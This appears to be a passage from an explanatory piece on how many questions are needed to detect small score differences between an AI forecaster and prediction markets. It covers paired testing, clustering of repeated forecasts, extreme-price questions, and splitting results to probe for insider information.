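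With a standard deviation of 0.10, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 780 questions. The factor is 2.8 rather than 2 because a test would miss a true difference of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting a difference of 0.005 would take four times as many questions. If the AI and the market answered different questions, so that their scores couldn't be paired, and their squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.25, each would need about 9,800 questions to detect a difference of 0.01, which is impractical.

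Repeated forecasts on one market don't count as independent questions. Bridgewater's 1,610 forecasts came from 322 markets, five from each. If the paired differences within a market had a correlation of 0.8, the 1,610 forecasts would carry about as much information as 380 independent questions. Ten contracts on the same election have a similar problem, so it is safer to treat them as one cluster.

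The choice of questions also affects the size of the difference. Dominus found that the average forecaster's score came closest to the market's, in relative terms, when the price was near 50%. When a price is already 2% or 98%, a competent forecaster will usually give nearly the same probability, so the paired difference will be close to zero. If half the questions are like that, a lead of 0.02 on the others shrinks to 0.01 overall. Leaving out questions with extreme prices makes the test more sensitive, but it also excludes the rare event that looked impossible to the public and certain to insiders. It is better to keep those questions and report their results separately.

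Only the separate results for each group bear directly on inside information. If an AI that hasn't seen the market price does worse than the market on secret decisions but not on questions that nobody can answer yet, insiders are a plausible reason, although traders may also have found public clues that the AI missed. Comparing the gaps in two groups takes more data than measuring one gap. With the same standard deviation, detecting a 0.01 difference between the two gaps would take about 1,570 questions in each group. ForecastBench has 250 market questions in a round, and few of them concern decisions already made in secret.
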